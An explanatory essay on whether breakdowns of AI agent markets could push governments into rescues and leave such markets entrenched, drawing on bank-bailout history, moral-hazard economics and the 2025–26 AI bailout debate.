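# Could Failures of AI Agent Economies Lead to Public Rescue and Entrenchment?

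## What agent economies are, and what rescue and entrenchment would mean

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as making purchases or payments, with little step-by-step human direction. Agents have begun to shop, negotiate and move money for people and firms. If markets run by agents come to handle a large share of ordinary trade, a breakdown could hurt people who have never used an agent. Would governments then feel bound to rescue those markets? And would the rescue, or simply dependence on these markets, leave a society unable to get rid of them even when they do harm?

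Suppose that most of a country's grocers hand their ordering to purchasing agents, which watch stock levels, collect offers from the suppliers' own agents, agree on prices and pay, thousands of times a day. The grocers lay off their human buyers. Then the orders stop. Fresh food runs out within days, and hardly anyone at the shops still knows which suppliers to call or what terms to ask for. A minister could lend money to the company that runs the agents, order it to keep operating, or wait for the shops to find another way to buy. Present-day agents are a long way from running a country's food supply, but the example contains the main elements of the problem.

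*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly at Google DeepMind, defines an agent economy as a set of "linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another". The definition should be slightly wider, to include agents' trade with people and firms, because losses would spread through that trade to the rest of the economy.

Tomašev and colleagues sort agent economies along two dimensions. The first is origin. An intentional economy is built for a purpose such as safe testing, while an emergent one arises as a by-product of many people adopting agents. The second is permeability, which is how much the agent economy and the rest of the economy affect each other. An economy that is both emergent and fully permeable is, they concede, just AI agents taking part in the existing economy. A perfectly sealed one would be useless, since nobody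 outside could buy anything from it. The practical choice is therefore how permeable to make an agent economy. They suggest, for example, giving agents their own currency and supervising its exchange for ordinary money, so that a crisis among agents spreads less easily to the rest of the economy.

No single actor sets how permeable an agent economy is. A grocer who keeps human buyers is still exposed to the agent economy if every supplier sells through agents. Permeability also rises as agents handle a larger share of all trade, even if nobody decides that it should. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect a large, permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless somebody intervenes.

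### How agents deal and pay

To trade, agents have to exchange messages with other software. The Model Context Protocol gives an agent a standard way to use outside tools and data, and Agent2Agent lets agents from different makers communicate. Rival AI companies are working together on more shared standards, according to PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026).

Agents can pay for things in several ways, one of which is prepaid API credit (an API is an interface that lets one program send requests to another). A firm buys credit from a model company in dollars, and its agents spend it as they use the model. The economist Korinek (2025), in *Financial Stability Challenges in the Age of AI*, saw these credits as the beginnings of a parallel financial system. In June 2025 he put the market at about $10 billion a quarter, six times its size a year earlier. Dollars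 fully backed the credits, but the amount of model use a credit could buy kept changing because prices kept falling. The estimate is now well out of date. It also measures what customers spend on running models, which is closer to the agents' operating costs than to the value of their trade.

Card networks are also adapting their existing systems to purchases that an agent starts. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets an agent prove its identity to a shop. Google's Agent Payments Protocol relies on signed "mandates" that set out what the agent may do, under what conditions and within what limits, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*. In April 2026, Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. Mastercard has partnered with OpenAI and the Chinese company Tencent, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI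 and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026).

Agents can also pay with stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The best-known scheme is x402, from the crypto exchange Coinbase. An agent asks a website for something, such as a page of data, and the site replies with a price. The agent then attaches a stablecoin payment to its next request and gets the data. Stablecoins are attractive for very small, frequent payments. PYMNTS's *AI Micropayments Point to Crypto’s Role in Agentic Commerce* (2026) points out that card processing costs too much for these. CryptoSlate estimates that at $25 an hour, a person's time to confirm one payment costs between 3 and 10 cents. That is more than the price of a one-cent purchase, which creates a financial incentive to let agents make such payments without human approval.

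Card and crypto payment systems are converging. Visa notes that MPP, another payment protocol from the crypto side, now settles in ordinary money as well as on a blockchain, and that several card protocols are adding stablecoins. This is convenient for shops, but it also removes a separation that might have kept trouble on one side from reaching the other.

### How much they trade

AI agents do very little buying so far, although headline numbers can make it look like more. The software company Salesforce forecast that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide in the week of Black Friday 2026, or 21% of the total, according to TMTPost's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026). That figure includes any sale in which AI played some part, such as a recommendation. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to US retail sites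 from AI services rose 91% on Cyber Monday compared with the year before, but these are visits by people who click through and do the buying themselves.

Orders that agents place themselves appear to be a small share of online spending. Citing a New York Times report, Landymore (2026) writes in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million of these orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same shopping days of 2025, so the agents' orders equal about 0.05% of the previous year's total. Stripe is only one processor, but the share would remain small unless its figure were an enormous undercount. For comparison, Adobe put US online spending over the five days from Thanksgiving at $48.6 billion.

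Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the fraud-prevention company's own network of merchants, reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders as in the 2025 peak season. Forter doesn't give the absolute number of agent orders, which could still be small if there were very few to begin with. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for purchases people made directly.

Forter's data on how agents placed their orders matter more to the argument than the multiple does. In the last week of November, 80% of agents' orders went through shops' ordinary web pages, up from just 15% in early September. The agents filled in the forms as a person would. Only 20% of orders used a protocol designed for agents. This is roughly the emergent, permeable economy that Tomašev and colleagues predicted, since most of the agents' orders went through the same pages that people use.

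Muse, an agent that Meta introduced in September, placed 53% of the orders in that last week, followed by xAI's Grok with 19% and ChatGPT with 18%. Three products therefore made nine-tenths of the purchases, which looks risky if one of them fails. Yet Muse went from no orders to more than half in about ten weeks. Most of those orders must be new business, given how fast the total grew, but Muse's rise suggests that shoppers currently have little tying them to any one agent.

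Low public trust is slowing the adoption of AI agents. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, cites survey figures showing that 54% of adults have used AI for a shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said much the same in September, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026).

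The stablecoin figures are also small, and they are uncertain. A study by the crypto firm Keyrock, summarised in Coin Insider's *Crypto Rails Become AI Agents' Payment Layer*, found that agents settled about $73 million in 176 million transactions between May 2025 and April 2026, or about 41 cents each. The x402 project's own counter showed $24 million in a 30-day period as of late August 2026, according to Stablecoin Insider. But the crypto security company OpenZeppelin (2026) quoted almost identical numbers in early July, so the counter may not have been updating. CryptoSlate's adjusted figures are far lower, with a peak of $5.15 million in November 2025 followed by a 77% fall to about $1.2 million. Even at $24 million a month, agent payments would be less than 0.1% of the $390 billion a year that the consultancy McKinsey estimates for real stablecoin payments of all kinds.

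These counts mostly cover shoppers and small purchases of data. They would largely miss orders for parts that a manufacturer's agent places with a supplier's agent. Such orders are closer to the grocers' case and probably matter more for any rescue.

### Four things that can fail

"The agent economy collapsed" could describe at least four different events, and they call for different remedies.

The operator, the company that runs the agents and sells their services to the grocers, can fail if it goes bankrupt or if criminals take over its agents. The models and payment systems would still work, so the harm would depend mostly on how fast the grocers could move to another operator.

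The provider of the underlying model can fail. Many operators rent the same few models, so if a provider withdraws a model, suffers a long outage or releases a faulty update, competing operators may all stop at the same time. Switching operators would then not help the grocers.

The system for payment and settlement (the final transfer of money that ends a debt) can fail. Agents would keep making deals, but suppliers wouldn't get paid and so wouldn't ship. A stablecoin might fall below the dollar it is meant to be worth, or a card network might block agents' purchases after a wave of fraud. Keyrock found that 98.6% of agents' blockchain payments used a single stablecoin, USDC, so there are few widely used alternatives for those payments.

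Lastly, the market itself can fail while every company in it is healthy. For example, a few late deliveries might lead the grocers' agents to expect a shortage. They would order double, the suppliers' agents would raise prices, and the other agents would take the higher prices as proof that the shortage is real. Tomašev and colleagues point to the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010 as a warning of such failures. There may be no bankrupt firm to lend to in such a case, which makes the usual bailout tools a poor fit.

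All four differ from a fall in AI companies' share prices or a default on the debts that pay for data centres. When shares fall, shareholders are poorer but the models keep running. When a data-centre owner defaults, lenders take a loss, but someone else can run the buildings and chips. The US telecoms company WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, and its network kept carrying calls. The four can also happen without a fall in share prices or a default. An operator can be too small to affect stock markets and still be the one that every grocer in a region uses. A model provider can have a disastrous outage in its most profitable year. A stablecoin's value depends on its issuer's reserves, which need have nothing to do with AI, and a spiral of panic orders is an event with no assets or debts of its own.

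A financial failure could become a failure of the agent economy if a model company ran out of money and switched off its service. But the public argument over bailing out AI companies is mostly about their investors and lenders, so resolving it would not settle how a government would respond if a failure of the agent economy left store shelves empty.

### What counts as a rescue

A public rescue is any use of public money, guarantees or legal powers to spare a failing firm or market, or its users, from losses. That takes in a good deal more than handing cash to a company:

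- The state can put in capital by buying shares in the operator or the model provider.
- It can lend. Central banks traditionally do this in a panic, for firms that can offer good security. An agent operator that owns little besides software might have nothing suitable to offer.
- It can guarantee debts, for instance by promising that holders of a stablecoin will get their full dollar. If people believe the promise, it may cost nothing.
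- It can compensate users directly and let the operator go under.
- Authorities can cancel trades. The London Metal Exchange, a private company with regulatory duties, did this in March 2022 when it cancelled several hours of nickel trades after a price spike. Such a step spends no public money and moves losses from one set of traders to another.
- Regulators can relax rules, such as a requirement to hold a certain amount of capital, so that a weak firm can stay open.
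- The state can order or pay for a service to continue. When the British contractor Carillion collapsed in 2018, the government funded the continuation of its work in schools, hospitals and prisons. The shareholders still lost their money.

The Carillion case shows that a government can save a service without saving the company that provides it. People who disagree about whether a rescue is likely sometimes have different items on this list in mind.

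A system is entrenched when it stays in place because it is too difficult or expensive to remove, even if it is harmful or a better one exists. This doesn't depend on how popular the system is. The grocers' agents would be entrenched if the grocers wanted to go back to human buyers but had none left and no supplier would take a telephone order, but not if the grocers kept the agents because they buy well.

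### The argument as a chain

The worry about rescue and entrenchment is really several claims in a row:

1. Dependence grows. Firms and households hand over so much buying, selling and paying that they can't quickly do it any other way. The 2026 figures for consumer purchases put this at its very beginning.
2. A failure spreads. Trouble that starts with one operator, model, payment system or market reaches people outside it. Korinek predicted in 2025 that the next crash might come from the agent economy, and central bankers have since given warnings of their own. Low permeability, or a quick substitute, would stop the chain here.
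3. The state steps in, because the harm from standing aside looks worse than the cost of acting. It might instead let the failure run, or have a procedure ready that closes the firm and keeps the service going.
4. The rescue encourages risk. Economists call this moral hazard: people take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Operators might spend less on backup systems, and grocers might not bother to keep a second supplier of agents. How strong the effect is should depend on whom the rescue spared. Owners who lost everything have learned a different lesson from owners who got a loan.
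5. The system becomes harder to remove. The rescued firms grow, their customers rely on them further, and the next government faces a higher price for shutting them down.

A chain like this is less likely than it feels when told as a story. If each of the five steps had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a chance of about 17%. Those numbers are only illustrative, and deeper dependence on agent markets could raise all five probabilities together, because it makes a failure more damaging, a rescue more tempting and a shutdown more expensive. Dependence alone might also entrench agent markets without any crisis or rescue, so showing that governments would never bail them out would settle the question of rescue but not the question of entrenchment.

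## The view that dependence would force governments to step in

The case for expecting a rescue comes mostly from the study of banks. Governments have often promised to let banks fail and then saved them. Economists explain that even a government that cares only about the public and reasons correctly at every step can end up rescuing a firm it had sworn to abandon. If this also holds for agent markets, the minister with the empty grocery shelves has less freedom to refuse a rescue than it seems.

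### Continental Illinois

The modern debate began with Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank that was the seventh-largest in the United States. Its business lending grew from about $5 billion in 1976 to more than $14 billion in 1981, according to *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*, a chapter in a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits. Continental also bought $1 billion of loans from Penn Square, an Oklahoma bank that lent recklessly to oil and gas drillers and failed in July 1982. Illinois law barred banks from running branches, so Continental had few ordinary savers and relied on large short-term deposits, many of them from abroad. Insured deposits made up only about 15% of its liabilities, according to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*.

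In early May 1984, rumours spread that the bank was close to bankruptcy. Over ten days it lost about 30% of its funding, mostly through electronic transfers by large, uninsured depositors. Sixteen other banks arranged a $4.5 billion loan package, but the run continued.

Regulators worried about the almost 2,300 smaller banks that kept money at Continental, which provided services to them. The FDIC counted 66 that had more money there than their capital (the owners' funds, which absorb losses), and another 113 that had an amount between half and all of their capital there. The regulators also thought that depositors might withdraw their money from other big banks that looked weak, such as First Chicago and Manufacturers Hanover. A week after the rescue, rumours about Manufacturers Hanover's funding cut its share price by 11% in a day.

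On May 17 the FDIC promised to protect Continental's depositors and general creditors in full, although deposit insurance covered only $100,000 per depositor. The FDIC and a group of commercial banks put in $2 billion, and the Federal Reserve said it would lend whatever cash the bank needed. Regulators looked for a buyer for two months and found none. In July the FDIC took on $4.5 billion of bad loans, injected $1 billion of new capital, acquired 80% of the parent company and removed the top managers. The shareholders lost almost everything, and the R Street Institute points out that the rescue was really a bailout of the bank's creditors. The FDIC's final loss was about $1.1 billion.

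Staff of the House Banking Committee thought the FDIC had exaggerated the danger to small banks, because its count ignored both their insurance and the money they would have recovered from Continental's assets. William Isaac, the FDIC's chairman, replied that he had never expected all of them to fail. But he said they would probably have lost more than $1 billion between them, some would have failed, and a slow liquidation would have frozen their money. Researchers who later examined other banks' share prices found mixed and generally weak evidence that investors had expected the trouble to spread.

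The rescue may therefore have been unnecessary. That doesn't weaken the prediction that governments will step in by much, because officials had to decide within days and without the later research. An unneeded rescue would cost the government money and lead to some angry hearings, but officials who wrongly refused one might be remembered for starting a banking collapse.

At hearings that autumn, C. T. Conover, the official who supervised national banks, conceded that if one of the very largest failed, "we don't have a way right now" to handle it. The Wall Street Journal reported this as a policy of not letting any of the 11 largest banks fail. Congressman Stewart McKinney told Conover that there was now a new kind of bank, "called too big to fail", and the phrase came into common use.

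Conover described a missing procedure more than a policy. One FDIC economist later added that the agency couldn't have paid off Continental's depositors in a reasonable time "without looking incompetent". A government that has no orderly way to close a firm may rescue it because it has no alternative ready. This matters for agent markets, where no government has experience comparable to the FDIC's in closing banks.

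### Why a sensible government breaks its word

Only weeks before the run on Continental, the FDIC was still trying to get large depositors to keep an eye on their banks. In 1983 it had begun testing a "modified payoff" for bank failures, in which insured depositors got all their money but uninsured depositors got only a share, based on what the bank's assets would probably fetch. The agency used the method in 13 failures, most of them in March and April 1984. It then guaranteed everybody at Continental, which effectively ended the experiment.

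This is an example of time inconsistency, where a promise that is best to make beforehand is no longer best to keep later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the standard account, with houses on a flood plain as one example. Suppose society would be better off if nobody built there. If people believed the government would never pay for flood protection, they would stay away. But they know that once enough houses are standing, protecting them will be worth the money. So they build, and the government puts up the dams and levees.

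In the mathematical version there are two periods. People make decisions x₁ and x₂, the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and S measures how well society does. People choose x₁ (whether to build) with an eye on π₂ (whether levees will follow). By the second period the houses exist, so a government looking for the best π₂ takes x₁ as fixed. A government that could bind itself in advance would count one more term:

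∂x₁/∂π₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The part before the brackets is how much the expected levees change the number of houses. The part inside is how much society gains or loses from that change, including any effect on later decisions. Unless one of them is zero, the government should have committed to a different policy from the one that looks best in the second period.

The assumptions are fairly mild. People need only some idea of how officials respond to events, not perfect predictions of policy. Kydland and Prescott let officials weigh the entire future, but nothing makes later officials consider how people's expectations of them shaped decisions already made.

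Chari and Kehoe (2013), in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation*, apply the idea to bailouts. In their model, the threat of a costly bankruptcy gives managers a reason to do their jobs well. Once a firm is in trouble, the threat can no longer improve what its managers did, but a bankruptcy would still be costly, so a well-meaning government is tempted to prevent it.

Macey and Holdcroft argue in *Failure Is an Option* that politicians who face panicky markets and anxious voters "will always bail out" the institutions they consider too big to fail. "Always" is too strong, since the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt in 2008. But attempts to limit bailouts have a poor record. After Continental, regulators tried to leave it unclear who would get help, a policy they called "constructive ambiguity". L. William Seidman, who chaired the FDIC at the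 time, wrote that investors knew the largest banks were safe anyway. In 1991, Congress ordered the FDIC to choose the cheapest way of dealing with each failure, but left an exception for threats to the whole financial system. The FDIC extended its protection beyond the normal limits in 2008 and again in 2023.

### An invented example

A hypothetical example shows how the trap works. Suppose one company operates the purchasing agents for every grocer in a region. For $2 million, it can buy a backup, perhaps a second AI model and a standby team of human buyers, that ensures the service never halts. Without the backup, there is a 10% chance of a halt that would cost the company $30 million and the grocers and their customers a combined $50 million. The state can step in quickly enough to prevent all of these losses, at a cost to taxpayers of $25 million.

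If the operator expects no help, going without a backup costs it an average of 3 (10% of 30). The backup costs 2, so the operator buys it and nobody needs rescuing.

Now suppose there is no backup and the service has just halted. Officials who count only outsiders' losses, and not the company's, will still spend 25 to prevent 50. The operator can predict this, so it expects to lose nothing in a halt, skips the backup and saves 2. The public then faces a 10% chance of paying 25, an expected cost of 2.5, when the operator would otherwise have paid 2 for the backup itself. Officials can promise beforehand not to pay, but the operator has no reason to believe they would accept 50 in losses to save 25.

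The net waste in this example is only 0.5. A rescue can also do much less harm to incentives if the state gets the orders moving again but leaves the owners with part of their loss. The operator will still buy the backup if 10% of that remaining loss is more than 2, that is, if the owners stand to lose more than 20 of the original 30.

By that standard the Continental rescue looks quite good, because the shareholders were nearly wiped out. But it spared the big depositors and other lenders, who had the money and expertise to question the bank's decisions. In an agent market, the grocers could be in a similar position. If they expect the state to keep their orders flowing, they have less reason to pay for a second supplier of agents or to ask their operator about its backup.

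### Why firms might choose to fail together

With only one operator, every halt is a disaster. Competition can help, because a rival can take over a failed firm's customers. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, found that for banks this works only when few fail at once. The surviving banks can then buy the failed ones, and the regulator doesn't need to act. If many fail together, there aren't enough healthy buyers, and the regulator's best remaining option is to bail out some or all of them. A bank therefore has a reason to make the same investments as its competitors, since it is more likely to be bailed out if they fail too.

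Suppose the invented example has a second operator with the same costs and risks. If just one operator halts, the other takes over its grocers and outsiders lose only 10, so the state won't spend 25 to prevent that loss. If both halt, nobody can take over, outsiders lose 50 for each operator, and the state pays 25 for each.

Suppose the rival has no backup. An operator could use a different AI model that halts independently of the rival's, and also skip the backup. It would then halt alone 9% of the time (10% × 90%) and lose 30 with no help, for an expected cost of 2.7. It could instead buy the backup for 2. The cheapest option is to use the rival's model and skip the backup, because both operators would then halt in the same 10% of cases, the state would pay every time, and the operator's expected cost would be zero.

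Both operators could also end up keeping backups. If an operator's rival has a backup, a halt would affect only that operator and the government would not rescue it, so it would rather pay 2 for a backup than risk an average loss of 3. Neither operator would have a reason to change its choice alone, whether both have backups or neither does.

I have left out one thing that Acharya and Yorulmazer include, which is the survivor's profit.

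An operator with a backup stays open when its rival halts, and it can win the rival's grocers permanently. If those grocers are worth more than 20 to it, a 10% chance of gaining them is worth more than the backup costs, and the operator does better by keeping a backup than by copying its rival. The choice therefore depends on whether surviving alone is worth more than being rescued along with the rival. Acharya and Yorulmazer find that small banks have a stronger incentive to herd than large ones, so the problem isn't limited to large firms.

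Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, reach a similar result with a different model. Banks first decide how much to invest and how much to borrow short-term. A crisis may then hit, in which every bank needs fresh money to keep its projects going. A bank that held back some cash can carry on, while one that borrowed to the limit has to shrink unless credit gets cheaper. The authorities can't commit in advance to a policy, and their main tool is a cut in interest rates. The cut helps everyone who borrows, including people with bad projects, so it does some damage regardless of how many banks need it.

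Because of that fixed damage, the authorities won't act for one reckless bank, but they will for a whole reckless industry. In the extreme case where no bank has kept any cash, they rescue the banks if

(β − (1 − ρ₀)) × I ≥ L

Here β is the value to society of each dollar of investment that continues, 1 − ρ₀ is the subsidy needed to continue it, I is the banks' total investment and L is the fixed damage. When the condition holds, the model has at least two stable outcomes. If banks expect no rescue, they keep cash and don't need one. If they expect a rescue, they keep no cash and the authorities have to provide one. Society is better off in the first outcome, and the banks are better off in the second. Farhi and Tirole call the problem collective moral hazard, because each bank's risk-taking makes risk-taking safer for the others.

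They also let banks choose when to fail, and banks choose to fail together. In ordinary finance, by contrast, an investment is especially valuable if it does well when everything else does badly.

Macey and Holdcroft think breaking up the big firms would help, but Farhi and Tirole find that it makes no difference in their model unless a big bank's failure does more harm per dollar than a small one's. Chari (2014), in *Too Correlated to Fail*, makes the same case with an example in which all the banks are small and can lend to homebuyers in New York or Florida. If one state's housing market collapses, 30% of its mortgages fail, compared with 10% in the other state, and the government pays for the failures if they exceed 25% of all mortgages. When every bank lends only in New York, a collapse there brings a bailout. A bank that split its loans between the states would gain nothing in a New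 York collapse, because the government would pay for the failures anyway. In a Florida collapse it would do worse than the others, with 20% of its loans failing instead of 10%.

Dávila and Walther (2017), in *Does Size Matter?*, point out that a large bank borrows more than a small bank would because it knows its own borrowing can make a government bailout more likely. Small banks see this and borrow more as well.

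In these models, a government that can't avoid rescuing banks can still avoid moral hazard. *Cash in the market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures*, Acharya and Yorulmazer's companion paper, suggests helping the surviving banks to buy the failed ones. *Let the Worst One Fail* proposes a tournament in which the government supports the banks that performed best and closes the worst. A bank would then have a reason to be more careful than other banks, even if everyone knew that the government would save the banking system.

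### Too connected to fail

A firm can also be hard to abandon because so many others depend on it, directly or indirectly, that its collapse could bring down the system. Economists call such a firm "too connected to fail". Continental was both large and connected, but the list of 66 small banks with their whole capital at stake showed how a failure in Chicago could close banks across the Midwest.

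One way to measure this is to score each firm by adding up its links to other firms, with links to high-scoring firms counting for more. Each firm's score depends on the scores of others, so a computer can find them by solving a set of equations. A small firm may get a high score if a few very important firms rely on it. In an agent economy, one such firm could be a company that verifies agents' identities. It might have modest revenue and a few dozen employees, yet no agent could pay for anything while its service was down.

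Connection and correlation can each lead to many failures at once. The Cato Institute distinguishes a cascade, in which one firm's failure causes the next, from simultaneous failures. If the identity company fails and operators stop as a result, that is a cascade, and saving the company would end it. If the operators fail together because they all use the same faulty model, there may be no single firm to save.

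Kathleen Day, a historian of financial crises quoted in Marketplace's *The history of too big to fail* (2023), prefers the phrase "too essential to fail". It is probably the best of the three labels for agent markets, because the grocers care whether anyone else can order the food, not how large their operator is or how many links it has.

### From banks to agent markets

Time inconsistency applies easily to AI agent economies, because it requires only that the loss to outsiders exceed the cost of a rescue and that the operator can foresee this. But the rescue also has to work. Fear was driving the withdrawals from Continental, so a guarantee could at least slow them. A guarantee won't repair a faulty AI model or slow a spiral of automated orders. The invented example assumes that 25 buys a working service, which is plausible if the operator is bankrupt but much less so if nobody knows why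 the agents have stopped.

When operators in agent markets rely on the same AI model, their failures become correlated, which is what these economists worry about. Operators may all rent the same model because it is the best or the cheapest, even if they don't expect a bailout. Joint failure is therefore more likely than one would expect from the economists' models of banks alone, and a believable promise never to rescue anyone would remove only part of the problem.

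In consumer shopping, at least, three products dominate, which fits Dávila and Walther's account of firms big enough to influence the government's decision. But some of these products belong to companies as rich as Meta, which could pay for a repair themselves. The rapid rise of Meta's agent also suggests that shoppers can switch products easily. If so, an operator that stays open while its rivals are down could gain a great deal, and in Acharya and Yorulmazer's model the prospect of such gains discourages herding. Grocers whose stock systems are built around one operator would presumably switch more slowly than shoppers.

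Farhi and Tirole's mechanism applies less well to AI agents. It relies on an untargeted tool, the interest-rate cut, which wouldn't restart failed agents. If the state can help one operator without helping the rest, operators gain less protection from taking the same risks as each other. Some emergency measures, such as suspending a rule for the whole industry, are also untargeted, but it isn't obvious that governments would depend on them.

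Fast contagion would strengthen the case for a rescue by removing the alternatives. Regulators had ten days to watch the run on Continental and two months to look for a buyer. If agents trade every few seconds, there might be no time to find a new operator, let alone work out which firms deserve help. But speed could also make a rescue impossible if the damage is done before officials hear about it.

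The loss of human fallback probably matters most. In the invented example, a lone failure draws no rescue because a rival takes over and limits outsiders' losses to 10. If the grocers still employ people who can phone suppliers, those buyers could limit losses in the same way even if every operator halted at once, and governments would have little temptation to step in. Agents currently handle such a small share of trade that this fallback must be intact almost everywhere. The argument for a forced rescue is therefore about a possible future, and it gets stronger as companies lay off human buyers without replacing them.

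The biggest reason to doubt this view is that most agent operators hold no deposits. A bank owes its depositors money on demand and has lent most of it out, so a rumour can ruin a bank that would otherwise have survived. An agent operator loses income when customers leave, but it doesn't have to hand back billions of dollars at short notice. Banks also have a public insurer with a fund and legal powers, and nobody has set up an equivalent for agents.

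Continental complicates this objection, because insured savers had so little to do with its crisis. The run came from big uninsured creditors, and regulators acted mainly to protect other institutions. The banking argument therefore depends on whether others have money tied up in the firm that they can suddenly demand or lose. That is much more true of a stablecoin issuer, or a company that holds agents' funds between payment and delivery, than of a business that rents out purchasing agents, so the argument is strongest for the payment systems of an agent economy. For operators and model providers, the case has to rest on the service itself, which the state might be able to keep running without protecting the company or its lenders.

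### Who holds which part

Tomašev and colleagues predict a large and permeable agent economy, and Korinek raises the possibility of a crash that starts there. Macey and Holdcroft argue that bank rescues are unavoidable. Farhi and Tirole, Acharya and Yorulmazer, and Chari explain how expecting a rescue encourages banks to take risks. In the works described here, none of these banking scholars discusses AI agents, so applying their arguments to an agent economy is an inference. A reader can accept the claims about banks without accepting those about the agent economy, or the reverse.

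The last link, from rescue to entrenchment, gets the least support from this literature. Continental did not become permanent, since Bank of America bought it in 1994. The evidence is better that regulators found it hard to discipline the bank before it needed a rescue. According to the journalist William Greider, whose account the FDIC relays, Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker and Conover urged Continental's directors to change its management and lending after Penn Square failed in 1982. The directors refused and warned that the regulators would be blamed if the bank collapsed. The regulators took no formal action to force the changes, and the decision on a rescue was still two years away.

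## The view that failed agent markets would be left to fail

Governments let large companies go bankrupt fairly often, even ones that millions of people use. In December 2002, a US government board refused to guarantee a $1.8 billion loan for United Airlines, and United filed for bankruptcy five days later. Its planes kept flying while it spent just over three years cutting costs and shedding debts under court protection. Its old shareholders ended up with nothing. People who doubt that agent markets would be rescued expect a failed operator to fare more like United than like Continental Illinois.

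### What survives a bankruptcy

When an agent operator becomes insolvent, its software, its contracts and its records of what each grocer usually buys remain usable. So do an insolvent model provider's chips and model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. Weights are computer files, so a buyer with enough chips and the right staff can copy them to another data centre and run the same model there.

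US bankruptcy law is designed to keep useful businesses going. Once a company files under Chapter 11, its creditors have to stop collecting, and its managers can usually keep running it with a new loan that is repaid before most older debts. The company can then give its creditors shares in place of what it owes them, as United did, or the court can approve a sale of the whole business, free of most of its old debts, within weeks, or days in an emergency. Banks can't use Chapter 11, which is partly why the FDIC has its own powers to close them.

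A sale has to be quick to remove the temptation of a rescue. In the invented example, a halt cost outsiders $50 million and the state could prevent this for $25 million. Suppose the losses build up at $5 million a day for ten days. If officials expect a sale to get the orders moving in less than five days, waiting will cost outsiders less than a rescue would cost taxpayers. If the sale takes two weeks, outsiders lose the full $50 million, and a rescue at half that cost looks worthwhile.

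Many customers wouldn't wait for a failed company to be sold. Shoppers took up Meta's Muse within about ten weeks, so they could probably leave a failed agent just as quickly. The surviving companies would need spare computing capacity to serve them, and might be able to rent it from the bankrupt one. But if several providers are in trouble at once, the most likely buyers will also be short of cash, as Acharya and Yorulmazer found for banks.

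Bankruptcy helps most when the only problem is money. If a provider releases a faulty model, a new owner will have the same faulty model. If agents' panic orders have driven up prices, there may be no bankrupt company to sell. If a payment company fails, bankruptcy can hurt its users at first, because the court may freeze money the company was holding for them, as happened to customers of several crypto firms in 2022.

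The government also has fewer duties to an agent operator's customers than to a bank's. The FDIC has to pay insured depositors when a bank fails, but no law requires the government to compensate a grocer whose shelves are empty because an agent operator failed. Officials would have to ask Congress for the money unless they could stretch an existing power to cover it.

Congress might refuse to rescue failed agent markets because voters hate bailouts. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argue in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* that Barack Obama's presidency suffered from the perception that it had rescued bankers and left ordinary people to fend for themselves. On September 29, 2008, after many angry calls from constituents, the House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion rescue of the financial system. Share prices plunged, and the House passed an amended version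 on October 3, so the public's anger delayed the rescue by four days.

### The bailout debate of 2025 and 2026

US politicians have already started promising not to rescue AI companies. The debate intensified on November 5, 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke about paying for data centres at a Wall Street Journal conference. She suggested that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", according to Tangermann's *Trump Admin Says It’s Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*. She retracted this the same night, writing that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop" and that the word had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*.

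David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, announced the next day that there would be no federal bailout. He wrote that the country had at least five major model companies and that "If one fails, others will take its place", according to Semafor's *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, Tom's Hardware reported. Unnamed officials then confirmed that the administration was not considering a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

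Senator Elizabeth Warren wasn't reassured, and pointed out in a letter to the White House, posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2025), that OpenAI had already asked for tax credits, loans and loan guarantees. Subsidies for new construction aren't a rescue, since nothing has failed yet, but Warren suspected that OpenAI was deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that officials would one day have to rescue it.

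Weeks after ruling out a bailout, Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of US economic growth and that a reversal would risk a recession. "We can’t afford to go backwards", he added. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* treats the post as an early hint of a bailout, though Sacks did not ask for one. His two statements are compatible, because the first was about a single company and the second about the whole sector. Together, though, they resemble the situation in Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, where the government can let one bank fail but not all of them. An investor could reasonably conclude that it is safest to fail at the same time as others.

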